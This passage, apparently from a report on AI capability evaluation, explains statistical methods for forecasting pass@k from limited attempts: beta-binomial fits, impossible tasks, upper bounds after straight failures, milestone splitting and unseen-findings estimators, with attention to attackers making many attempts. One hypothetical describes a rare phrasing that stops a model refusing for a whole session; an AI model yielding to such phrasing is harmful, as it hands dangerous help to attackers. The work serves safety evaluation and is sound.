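where B is the beta function, a standard integral that any statistics package can calculate. This is called the beta-binomial distribution. It averages the ordinary binomial probability over all the values that p might have. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across the tasks and has a computer search for the α and β that make the product largest. Tasks may have different numbers of attempts, and those with no successes need no special treatment. The model takes ten failures in ten attempts as a sign that p is probably small, without concluding that it is zero.

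The forecast follows from α and β. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, write the probability that all k attempts fail as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors approach 1 because a task that is still unsolved after many attempts is probably hard. Pass@k is 1 minus the product of the factors. For large k, the product shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), so α corresponds to the power-law exponent a. The formula also applies to small k, where the power law doesn't yet hold.

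### A worked forecast, with and without impossible tasks

Suppose that an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 200 tasks and the fit gives α = 1 and β = 9, the distribution with an average success rate of 10% used earlier. Typically, about 95 tasks would have no successes, 53 would have one, 28 would have two and 24 would have more. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each task is 9/(9 + k), or 0.9% at k = 1,000. The evaluator would therefore forecast that 1,000 attempts at each task would solve all but about two of the 200, including about 93 of the 95 that the model has not solved yet.

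Now suppose 5% of the tasks are impossible for the model and the others follow the same distribution as before. The unsolved share becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 9/(9 + k). The table compares the two sets. Its last row shows a single Beta distribution, with α = 0.90 and β = 8.53, that has the same average and spread of p as the set with impossible tasks.

| Distribution of p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
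|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,9) | 10.0% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 95% Beta(1,9), 5% impossible | 9.5% | 50.0% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Single Beta matched to the second row | 9.5% | 50.2% | 89.8% | 98.6% |

At ten attempts, the impossible tasks lower the result by 2.6 percentage points, a gap that chance could again easily hide. At 1,000 attempts, they raise the unsolved share from 0.9% to 5.8%. The matched Beta distribution does not help detect the problem either, because it agrees with the true pass@10 to within 0.2 points. Yet it forecasts that only 1.4% of tasks will be unsolved at 1,000 attempts.

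A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to tasks whose success probability p is exactly zero, so it treats impossible tasks as very hard ones, and its forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. An evaluator may use it to forecast success at a stated number of attempts, but should not treat its forecast for very large numbers of attempts as an estimate of the ceiling.

Tironi and colleagues loosen the assumption by fitting a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, one of which could in principle represent the nearly impossible tasks, whose success rates are close to zero. They choose the number of distributions using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. In 95% of their fits to repeated attempts, this resulted in a single distribution, so sparse data seldom provide enough evidence to separate the nearly impossible tasks from the rest.

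### Spending more attempts on the unsolved tasks

More attempts at unsolved tasks can separate very hard tasks from impossible ones, at least up to the k of interest. Kazdan and colleagues' algorithm gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by choosing the task with the fewest attempts. Solved tasks therefore get no more attempts until every task has been solved.

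Retrying only the unsolved tasks can take far fewer attempts than sampling every task equally. In the example of 200 tasks, suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at every task, then continues with each unsolved task until it is solved or reaches 300 attempts in total. About 6 tasks will remain unsolved if none are impossible, and about 16 if 5% are impossible, a difference the evaluator could notice. This takes roughly 7,100 attempts in the first case and 9,700 in the second, compared with 60,000 for 300 attempts at every task.

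Kazdan and colleagues support the idea with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the evaluator already knew each task's success probability p, the best number of attempts at a task would be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for a forecast at k = 1,000. The model will almost certainly solve much easier tasks within k attempts and fail to solve much harder ones. Real evaluators don't know p, so favouring unsolved tasks only approximates this allocation.

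The method helps most when a list has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. If the model fails at nearly everything, there are few solved tasks to take attempts from, so the allocation is close to uniform. This will often happen in tests of a dangerous capability that the model has barely begun to acquire. Kazdan and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on simulated data, but say that on their real datasets they could not easily separate it from the benefit of the better fit.

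### How accurate the forecasts have been

For their main test, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 tasks. The tasks came from CodeContests (competitive programming), MATH (competition mathematics) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse), with three to six models on each. They used each method to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 10,000 from a total of between 10 and 10,000 attempts, and treated the full record as the truth. Even the largest total gives fewer than 100 attempts per task on average, so the highest k was more than 100 times the average number of attempts per task.

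The beta-binomial forecast, with attempts directed towards unsolved tasks, was the most accurate across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was about a third as large.

Tironi and colleagues tested shorter forecasts and reported errors in percentage points. For 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, each with 80 attempts per task, they used only five attempts per task to forecast results at k = 60. They scored forecasts on the average of two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60. On competition mathematics, with 30 to 53 tasks per benchmark, the typical error was about 5 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the shortcut of putting observed success rates straight into the formulas. On 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points compared with 13.7.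 Each fit used many more tasks on the science set, but that set also differed in difficulty and in the models tested.

They also calculate confidence intervals from the same fit, without more sampling. For 20 models on a 30-task mathematics competition, every 95% interval for pass@60 contained the value from the full record. But the intervals were 25 points wide on average, so an evaluator with 30 tasks and five attempts at each learns rather little about pass@60. They recommend the direct estimate of Chen and colleagues whenever the record contains at least k attempts per task, and the fitted model only when it contains fewer.

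Such intervals assume that the fitted form is right, which the recorded attempts cannot guarantee. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that a fixed number of attempts per task generally leaves pass@k at larger k undetermined. In the paper's example, which uses 127 school mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B succeeded in more than 20% of attempts on every problem but one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A beta-binomial fit to 64 attempts per problem understated the share still unsolved at k = 1,000 by a factor of at least 85. The absolute error was only about a quarter of one problem, but it would matter a good deal if that problem were the dangerous task on the list.

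### Forecasts for agents

An agent works through many steps with tools, so one attempt is a complete run. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix. The share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one run to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time fixed 43% in a single run. At 2024 prices, five runs of the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one run of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold, for less than a third of the cost. An evaluator who tests only the strongest model, and only once, may therefore miss what an attacker could afford to do with repeated runs of a weaker model.

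Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in agent tests. If M tasks stand for a wider class of tasks, and the agent makes N runs at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks and v is the average of p(1 − p). More runs shrink only the second term. With 100 tasks following Beta(1,9), going from 10 runs per task to 1,000 lowers the standard error from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9, and it can go no lower without more tasks. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 tasks, the first term disappears and more runs can make the estimate as exact as desired. The same distinction applies to pass@k. A precise forecast for a hundred hacking exercises is not an equally precise forecast for hacking in general, and no number of runs makes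 up for an unrepresentative list.

The beta-binomial tests described above used mathematics, science questions, programming contests and harmful requests, so they don't show how well the method works for long agent runs. The assumption of a constant p holds in a laboratory where every run starts from a fresh copy of the system. It may not hold on a live network, where a failed attack might get the attacker locked out, or might leave the attacker with a stolen password that makes the next attempt easier. Long runs can also vary greatly in cost, so a forecast for a thousand attempts may not convert easily into a forecast for a given sum of money.

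### Answers that a model can guess

At large k, a model can pass a task without having the skill that the task is meant to test. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. The tests in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stop at k = 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by chance.

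To check whether correct answers were guesses, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from Llama 3 8B to school mathematics problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. Fifteen of the answers were to the hardest problems, which the model got right at most 10% of the time. Of these, 11 had sound reasoning and one did not. The other three were to a problem whose official answer was wrong, so the model's mistakes were marked correct. The larger Llama 3 70B never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem was counted as unsolved. This check suggests that correct answers that turn up once in ten or twenty attempts are mostly not guesses. It is much weaker evidence about those that turn up once in several thousand attempts, which raise the far end of a curve such as Pythia-160M's.

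Unreliable graders have the same effect as guessing. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the tasks had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another, so an incorrect repair could pass by luck. Removing these tasks hardly changed Brown and colleagues' results. A task that a model can pass by luck once in a thousand attempts looks the same as a hard task with p = 0.001, and anyone fitting a distribution to the results will count the lucky passes as evidence of skill.

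An evaluator can prevent most lucky guesses by choosing tasks with answers that are too long to guess, such as a random 32-character string hidden on a server, or by requiring a working exploit instead of a multiple-choice answer. Where guessing remains possible, an evaluator can also report Cover@τ, which *Beyond Pass@k* defines as the share of tasks on which p is at least some threshold τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, and as k grows the weight moves towards thresholds near zero, where lucky guesses count as much as rare skill. Setting τ well above the guessing rate excludes lucky guesses, but also the rare real successes that a patient attacker could use. Cover@τ can therefore accompany pass@k but not replace it in a test for dangerous capabilities.

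### Attackers who cannot tell which attempt worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if no one could pick out the successful one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the choice was based instead on the probability the model assigned to its own words.

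The gap between how often at least one attempt is correct and how often the chosen answer is correct widens with more attempts. On competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one final answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the share of problems with a correct final answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because some wrong answer will nearly always be more common.

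A fairly good checker may not be enough either. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the incorrect ones. It then accepts about ten incorrect attempts for every correct one, so only 9% of the attempts it accepts are correct. More attempts produce more correct results but don't change that percentage.

How well pass@k describes a real threat depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a server can often tell whether an attempt worked, because they either gain access or don't, and many software flaws can be confirmed by a crash. In those cases pass@k is close to what the attacker would achieve. But a novice who samples 1,000 sets of instructions for making a dangerous substance may be unable to tell the one correct set from the 999 plausible ones without trying them in a laboratory. If the novice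 can try only ten and must choose them at random, the relevant figure is pass@10, however many sets the model has written.

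## What a limited number of attempts can establish

A fitted forecast relies on an assumption about how task difficulty varies. Without that assumption, an evaluator can conclude much less, and can calculate how much less.

### One task and no successes

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 16 attempts at a task all fail 85% of the time, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. But a row of failures does rule out large values of p. The usual limit is the value at which n straight failures would have had a 5% chance of happening:

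(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. After 100 failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3%. Limits calculated this way will be too low no more than 5% of the time.

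The limit applies to one attempt, but the attacker may make many. If p is at the limit, each attempt fails with probability 0.05^(1/n), so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Straight failures (n) | Limit on p | Limit for 10 attempts | Limit for 100 attempts | Limit for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
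| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.0051% | 0.051% | 0.51% | 5% |

An evaluator who has made only as many attempts as the attacker will make can't exclude a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. To bring the limit down to 5%, the evaluator needs 0.05^(k/n) to be at least 0.95, which means

n ≥ k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58k.

If an attacker has 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 58,400 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is no more than 5%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer. A 5% chance of success in k attempts corresponds to a success probability p of about 0.05/k per attempt, and bounding p at that level takes about 3/p, or 60k, failures, which is 60,000 for this attacker.

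Even a model that is safe enough may not produce such a record. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who wants to show that p is below 1%, which takes 299 straight failures. If p is really 0.5%, a run of 299 attempts will all fail only 22% of the time. For an even chance of producing 58,400 straight failures, a model would need a p of about 0.0012%, roughly a quarter of the limit being tested. An evaluator who restarts the count after each success loses the 95% confidence, because almost any model will eventually produce a clean run.

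Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the same difficulty by how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. For rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, it would take about 460,000 prompts without a harmful answer to lower the odds by a factor of 10.

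A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. One failure of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. These numbers are illustrative, and an evaluator would need good grounds for believing the 90% figure. A procedure that succeeds equally often on safe and dangerous models provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous, even if its success rate is high.

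### Many tasks with few attempts at each

Adding more tasks does not tighten the limit on p for any single task. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and all 1,000 attempts fail. The rule of three limits the average p to about 0.3%. But one of the tasks could have a p of 26%, because ten attempts at such a task all fail 5% of the time. An attacker who cared about that task would probably succeed within a few tries.

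Even when some attempts succeed, one attempt per task does little to determine pass@k for larger k. With a success rate of 10%, pass@k could be as low as 10% for every k, if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. It could also be as high as 1 − 0.9^k, if every task has a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt. The range is 10% to 65% at k = 10, and 10% to nearly 100% at k = 100. With a million tasks, the evaluator would know the success rate very precisely but still could not tell these two cases apart.

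A second attempt at each task shows how often both attempts succeed. Suppose both succeed on 2% of tasks, exactly one succeeds on 16%, and neither succeeds on 82%. Pass@10 must then lie between about 45% and 61%, a much narrower range than one attempt per task allows. Pass@1,000 can still be anything from 50% to 100%, because very different sets of tasks can produce the same results over two attempts. At the low end, the model has a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt at half the tasks, and the other half are impossible. At the high end, it always solves about 1% of the tasks and has about a 0.09 chance of success on each attempt at the others.

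Singh and Singh prove the general result. The chance of exactly c successes in n attempts at a task is

C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c).

The probability of a given number of successes in n attempts, when multiplied out, contains no power of p higher than p^n. So even with unlimited tasks, the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and up to n successes determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, which are called the first n moments of the distribution of p. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers up to p^k. When k is larger than n, the record doesn't directly measure the averages of the higher powers. Pass@k is then partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a range of values, however many tasks the evaluator tests. Testing more tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but measuring higher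 moments requires more attempts per task.

The missing moments can greatly affect the unsolved share after many more attempts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), a power law. Singh and Singh construct a second distribution, with p limited to a finite set of values, that produces exactly the same results at 64 attempts per task, but its unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. In another of their pairs, both distributions have the same power-law exponent and the same results at 64 attempts, but one has five times as many very hard tasks as the other. An evaluator who fits a power law to 64 attempts per task is therefore assuming that the law continues, because the counts alone are not enough to establish that.

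### Exceptions, and a bound that always holds

In special cases, only one distribution of p fits the moments. If the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, then p is the same for every task, and two attempts per task are enough to determine pass@k for every k. When p takes only a few distinct values, a larger number of attempts per task can also be enough. But an evaluator with a finite number of tasks can only estimate the moments, and so can't be sure that one of these cases applies.

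The theorem also treats the tasks as draws from a wider class and uses only the pooled counts. An evaluator who cares about a fixed list of tasks can still estimate each task's p from that task's own results. This estimate is imprecise after 16 failures, when p could be as high as 17%. Moving attempts to the unsolved tasks produces a different kind of record, but Singh and Singh warn that this cannot determine pass@k at large k without further assumptions.

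They also give a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks that remain unsolved after n attempts runs from a to b. Then with at least 95% confidence, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between

a^(k/n) and b.

The unsolved share will be highest if further attempts solve nothing new, and lowest if all tasks are equally hard, because it then shrinks as fast as possible.

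In the earlier example of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, about 95 tasks had no successes. The interval for the unsolved share after ten attempts is roughly 40% to 55%. At k = 1,000 the lower end becomes 0.4^100, which is practically zero, so pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The beta-binomial forecast from the same data was 99.1%. The bound is valid but of little use to someone who needs a cap on what an attacker could do, since it almost never excludes a pass@k of 100% when k is much larger than n. In simulations with data from Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, with 16 attempts per task, the typical bound on the unsolved share at k = 1,000 ran from practically zero to 42%, while the share in the full data was 6.7%.

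### What 16 or 64 attempts would have shown

Using all n moments gives a much narrower range than this bound. To see how narrow, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published records of 10,000 attempts per task. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true p, then calculated what an evaluator with unlimited tasks of the same kind could have concluded from 16 or 64 attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

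| Model and tasks | Share in the full record | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, competitive programming | 71% | 50–78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 1.5 for the programming problems and by a factor of more than 2,600 for the larger model on competition mathematics. The uncertainty comes mainly from tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is between about 1/k and 1/n, or 0.1% and 6% for k = 1,000 and n = 16. These tasks look nearly impossible after 16 attempts, but the model will probably solve most of them in 1,000.

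With 64 attempts, the range for school mathematics narrows almost to a single value. One of these problems is very hard and the rest are easy, so the moments are enough to separate it from the others and work out its p. The range for the programming problems is almost as narrow.

The columns for 64 attempts are more encouraging than any real test would be, because they assume the evaluator knows the moments exactly. Two of the four calculations needed more than 50 decimal digits to give an answer. With a real list of 127 problems, an evaluator can estimate the share of problems with a given number of successes to within a few percentage points at best.

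There is also no simple way to tell in advance how wide the range will be. Singh and Singh built artificial sets with the same nine hard tasks and changed only the success rates of the 119 easy ones. At 16 attempts per task, this changed the relative width of the range by a factor of 28.

Even 10,000 attempts per task leave some doubt about the success rate at k = 1,000. The model never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems. If p is exactly zero for those 87, an estimated 71% of all 140 problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator allows for the possibility that each of the 87 has a small, unknown p, the estimate falls to about 68%.

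### In defence of fitted models

Fitted models can still be useful despite these results, which Singh and Singh say neither validate nor refute beta-binomial forecasts in general. The ends of each range come from unusual sets of tasks, in which p takes only a few values and some tasks are either impossible or certain to be solved. If difficulty usually varies more smoothly, a fitted model will often be much closer to the truth than the width of the range suggests. The forecasts by Kazdan and colleagues and by Tironi and colleagues came close to results that were not used to fit the models.

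The theorem shows that such a forecast depends on the assumed shape. Two evaluators could fit different shapes to the same counts and get very different values of pass@1,000. If both shapes match the counts equally well, only more attempts per task can settle the disagreement.

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the results expected from 64 attempts per task, this time allowing a small p for tasks with no successes, and compared its forecasts with the full records. All three forecasts understated capability, predicting that more tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts than the full records suggested: 8.7% against an estimated 6.6% for the smaller model on competition mathematics, 4.3% against 3.0% for the larger model, and 72% against 68% for programming.

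On school mathematics, the forecast was instead too low, by a factor of at least 85. It was 0.001%, while the estimate from the full record was 0.21%, with a 95% interval of 0.09% to 0.38%. The 126 easy problems largely determine the fitted distribution, and a smooth curve that matches them has almost no weight near zero, where the one hard problem lies.

### Splitting a task into milestones

When every complete run fails, an evaluator can still learn from parts of the task. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong divided some tasks into milestones that the model had to pass in order. They started the model at each milestone from a prepared state, as though it had passed the earlier ones. If the milestones are the only way to complete the task, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of passing each milestone, given success at the earlier ones.

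Suppose a task has two steps and the model passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the whole task in an average of one in 400 runs. The chance that 100 runs of the whole task all fail is 78%. About 95 of those runs will fail at the first step and provide no information about the second. With 100 attempts at each step, the model would pass each about five times, and the product of the two success rates would usually be a reasonable estimate of 1/400. The variance of this estimate is about a tenth of the variance from running the whole task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task doesn't increase the variance when every step is necessary to complete it.

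Testing a task by milestones can support very low limits even without any successes. One of DeepMind's tests of whether a model could set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources had four milestones, and two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reports that DeepMind's researchers calculated a 97.5% upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run would succeed. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have supported a limit of only about 9%.

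That limit also concerns one run, and what it implies for an attacker with many attempts depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, as it would if an attacker saved a copy of the system after each step. The difference is so large because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need four successes in a row. At the highest milestone success rate consistent with the record, about 9% for each step, such an agent would almost certainly get the four successes it needs within 185 attempts.

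Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely than the rate measured in separate tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a counterexample. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in 1% of campaigns and fails in the other 99%. This might happen if one rare phrasing of the request stopped the model from refusing for the rest of the session. Separate tests of two steps would each show a success rate of 1%, giving a product of one in 10,000, but the true chance of completing both steps would be one in 100. Testing from prepared states can also make the estimate wrong, since a model may do better or worse from a prepared state than from the one its own earlier work would have left.

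The method can also fail when the model finds a route that bypasses the milestones. Højmark and colleagues tested it on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the model had passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When they looked only at the final answer, as one would with a real attack, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect the underestimate to be worse in a job such as fixing a large program, where the agent can start with any of several bugs.

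DeepMind's researchers had a fallback for milestones the model never passed. A human expert goes through several possible next actions, in order of the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first that seems useful. If the expert picks the i-th action, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is never more than one half, even when nearly every action would have worked. A task of ten trivial steps would therefore get an estimate of at most one in 1,024. Across the ten tasks in their experiments, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

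## Estimating how many findings remain unseen

An open-ended search has no list of unsolved tasks, so the evaluator knows only what the runs found and how often each finding appeared. Ecologists have long worked with records like this. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) retell the best-known case in *Estimating the number of unseen species*. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years.

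Most of the information about unseen species comes from the species that were rarely caught. A species that Corbet caught fifteen times would have turned up in almost any two years of trapping, so it reveals little about what he missed. He could easily have missed a species that he caught only once, and he probably did miss others about as rare. *STADS* similarly hypothesises that almost everything a software tester can learn about undiscovered behaviours comes from the rare ones already discovered.

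An evaluator may want to forecast the findings from the next run, from many more runs, or in total. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how much a search will find in a given time with how much there is to find. Without any assumption about how difficulty varies, a record of past findings can support a forecast over a limited range of further runs, but only a lower bound on the total.

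### The next run

Suppose each finding has its own chance p of turning up in a run, and the runs are independent. The probability that the first n runs miss a finding and run n + 1 finds it is p(1 − p)^n. The probability that the finding is a singleton, meaning it turns up in exactly one of the n + 1 runs, is (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n, because any of those runs could be the one. So the expected number of new findings in run n + 1 equals the expected number of singletons in all n + 1 runs, divided by n + 1. This identity is exact however much p varies between findings. *Forking* (2026) states the same identity for language data.

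The evaluator has not yet done run n + 1, so the usual estimate divides the number of singletons in the existing record by n. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking codes in the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953. The invented record from earlier has 30 singletons in 20 runs, so the next run should produce about 30/20 = 1.5 new findings.

Strictly, that figure is the expected rate for the twentieth run, and the rate for the next run will be slightly lower. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the drop per sample as 2f₂/n², where f₂ is the number of doubletons. For the invented record, this is 24/400, or 0.06 findings per run. Both the Good-Turing estimate and this estimate of the drop were close to the true values on artificial data where those values were known.

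Good and Turing considered samples that each contain one item, such as one butterfly or one word. The ratio is then a discovery probability, the chance that the next sample reveals something not yet seen, and it cannot exceed 100%. A run can make several findings, so 1.5 is the expected number of new findings in the next run, not a probability. For this case, *STADS* gives another ratio, which divides the singletons by the total number of findings across all runs, counting repeats. In the invented record that total is 135, so about 22% of the next run's findings should be new.

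Both figures differ from the chance that the next run will find anything new, which depends on whether findings tend to turn up together. If they turn up independently, that chance is at least 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. If instead one run in ten produces 15 new findings and the other nine produce none, the expected number is still 1.5, but the chance of finding anything new is only 10%.

Small records also leave a lot of room for error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for samples of one item each: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples lies within

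1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true discovery probability. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 samples and 16 points for 1,000. For 20 samples it is more than 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. The margin covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

### The next twenty runs

To look further ahead, let λ be the expected number of recorded runs that make a given finding. If the finding is rare in any one run, the chance that it appears in exactly j runs is close to e^(−λ)λ^j/j!, the Poisson formula. The record misses it with probability e^(−λ). A further set of runs, t times as large as the first, makes it with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The expected number of new findings is therefore the sum, over all findings, of

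e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)).

The second factor equals the series tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …. Multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives t times the chance of appearing once, minus t² times the chance of appearing twice, and so on. Adding up these chances over all findings gives the expected numbers of singletons, doubletons and so on, for which the evaluator can substitute the observed counts f₁, f₂, f₃:

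t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − ….

This formula does not contain the unknown values of λ. Good and George Toulmin published it in 1956. Corbet's first period and the forecast period are both two years, so t = 1, and the forecast is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

For the next 20 runs on the invented codebase, t is also 1, and the forecast is

30 − 12 + 7 − 4 + 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 22.

The formula's estimate of 22 is lower than the 30 the evaluator would expect if the rate stayed at 1.5 per run, because the formula allows for a slowdown. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 9 by Orlitsky and colleagues' variance formula, if findings turn up independently.

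Independence between runs matters most. Eriksson argues that a naturalist should treat days, rather than individual butterflies, as independent, because butterflies of the same species or habitat turn up together. He proves that the Good-Toulmin formula keeps its accuracy for such data, up to a constant factor, as long as the number of items per sample is limited. Genetic data have the same structure. In *More for less* (2019), each sample is a person's genome, which carries many variants, and the sample size in the formulas is the number of genomes.

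The limit on sample size is necessary. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in a single cave, so a survey finds either all of them or none. Something similar could happen when a model searches for bugs. If it tried an unusual line of attack in one run out of a thousand, and that attack exposed 200 flaws, a record of 20 runs would probably contain no sign of them.

### Further ahead than the record

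The Good-Toulmin formula breaks down when the forecast covers more runs than the record does. For the next 40 runs, t = 2, and the terms are

60 − 48 + 56 − 64 + 96 − 128 + 128 − 1,024 = −924.

The number of new findings cannot be negative. Nearly all of the error comes from the one finding that appeared in ten runs, which the formula multiplies by 2^10. Without that finding, the forecast would be +100, and if it had appeared in nine runs, the forecast would be +612. Yet a finding that appears so often gives almost no information about what remains unseen. The formula is still right on average, but for t above 1 its variance is so large that a single forecast is useless.

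Cutting the series off after a few terms doesn't solve the problem, because the last term kept can dominate the sum. The estimate tends to alternate between too high and too low as the cut-off moves by one term, so averaging over several cut-offs cancels much of the error. Orlitsky and colleagues call this smoothing. They choose the cut-off L at random and multiply the j-th term by the probability that L is at least j.

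For t = 2 and n = 20, their best rule sets L to the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. L is at least 1 with probability 75%, is 2 with probability 25%, and never exceeds 2. The forecast for the next 40 runs becomes

0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 48 = 33.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had derived an earlier version in 1976, by a different argument. In their version, L is the number of successes in k trials, each with probability 1/(t + 1), and the user chooses k. The forecast is 32 with k = 3 and 40 with k = 10. The estimate from these methods is therefore that forty more runs would bring a number of new findings somewhere in the thirties, before allowing for chance.

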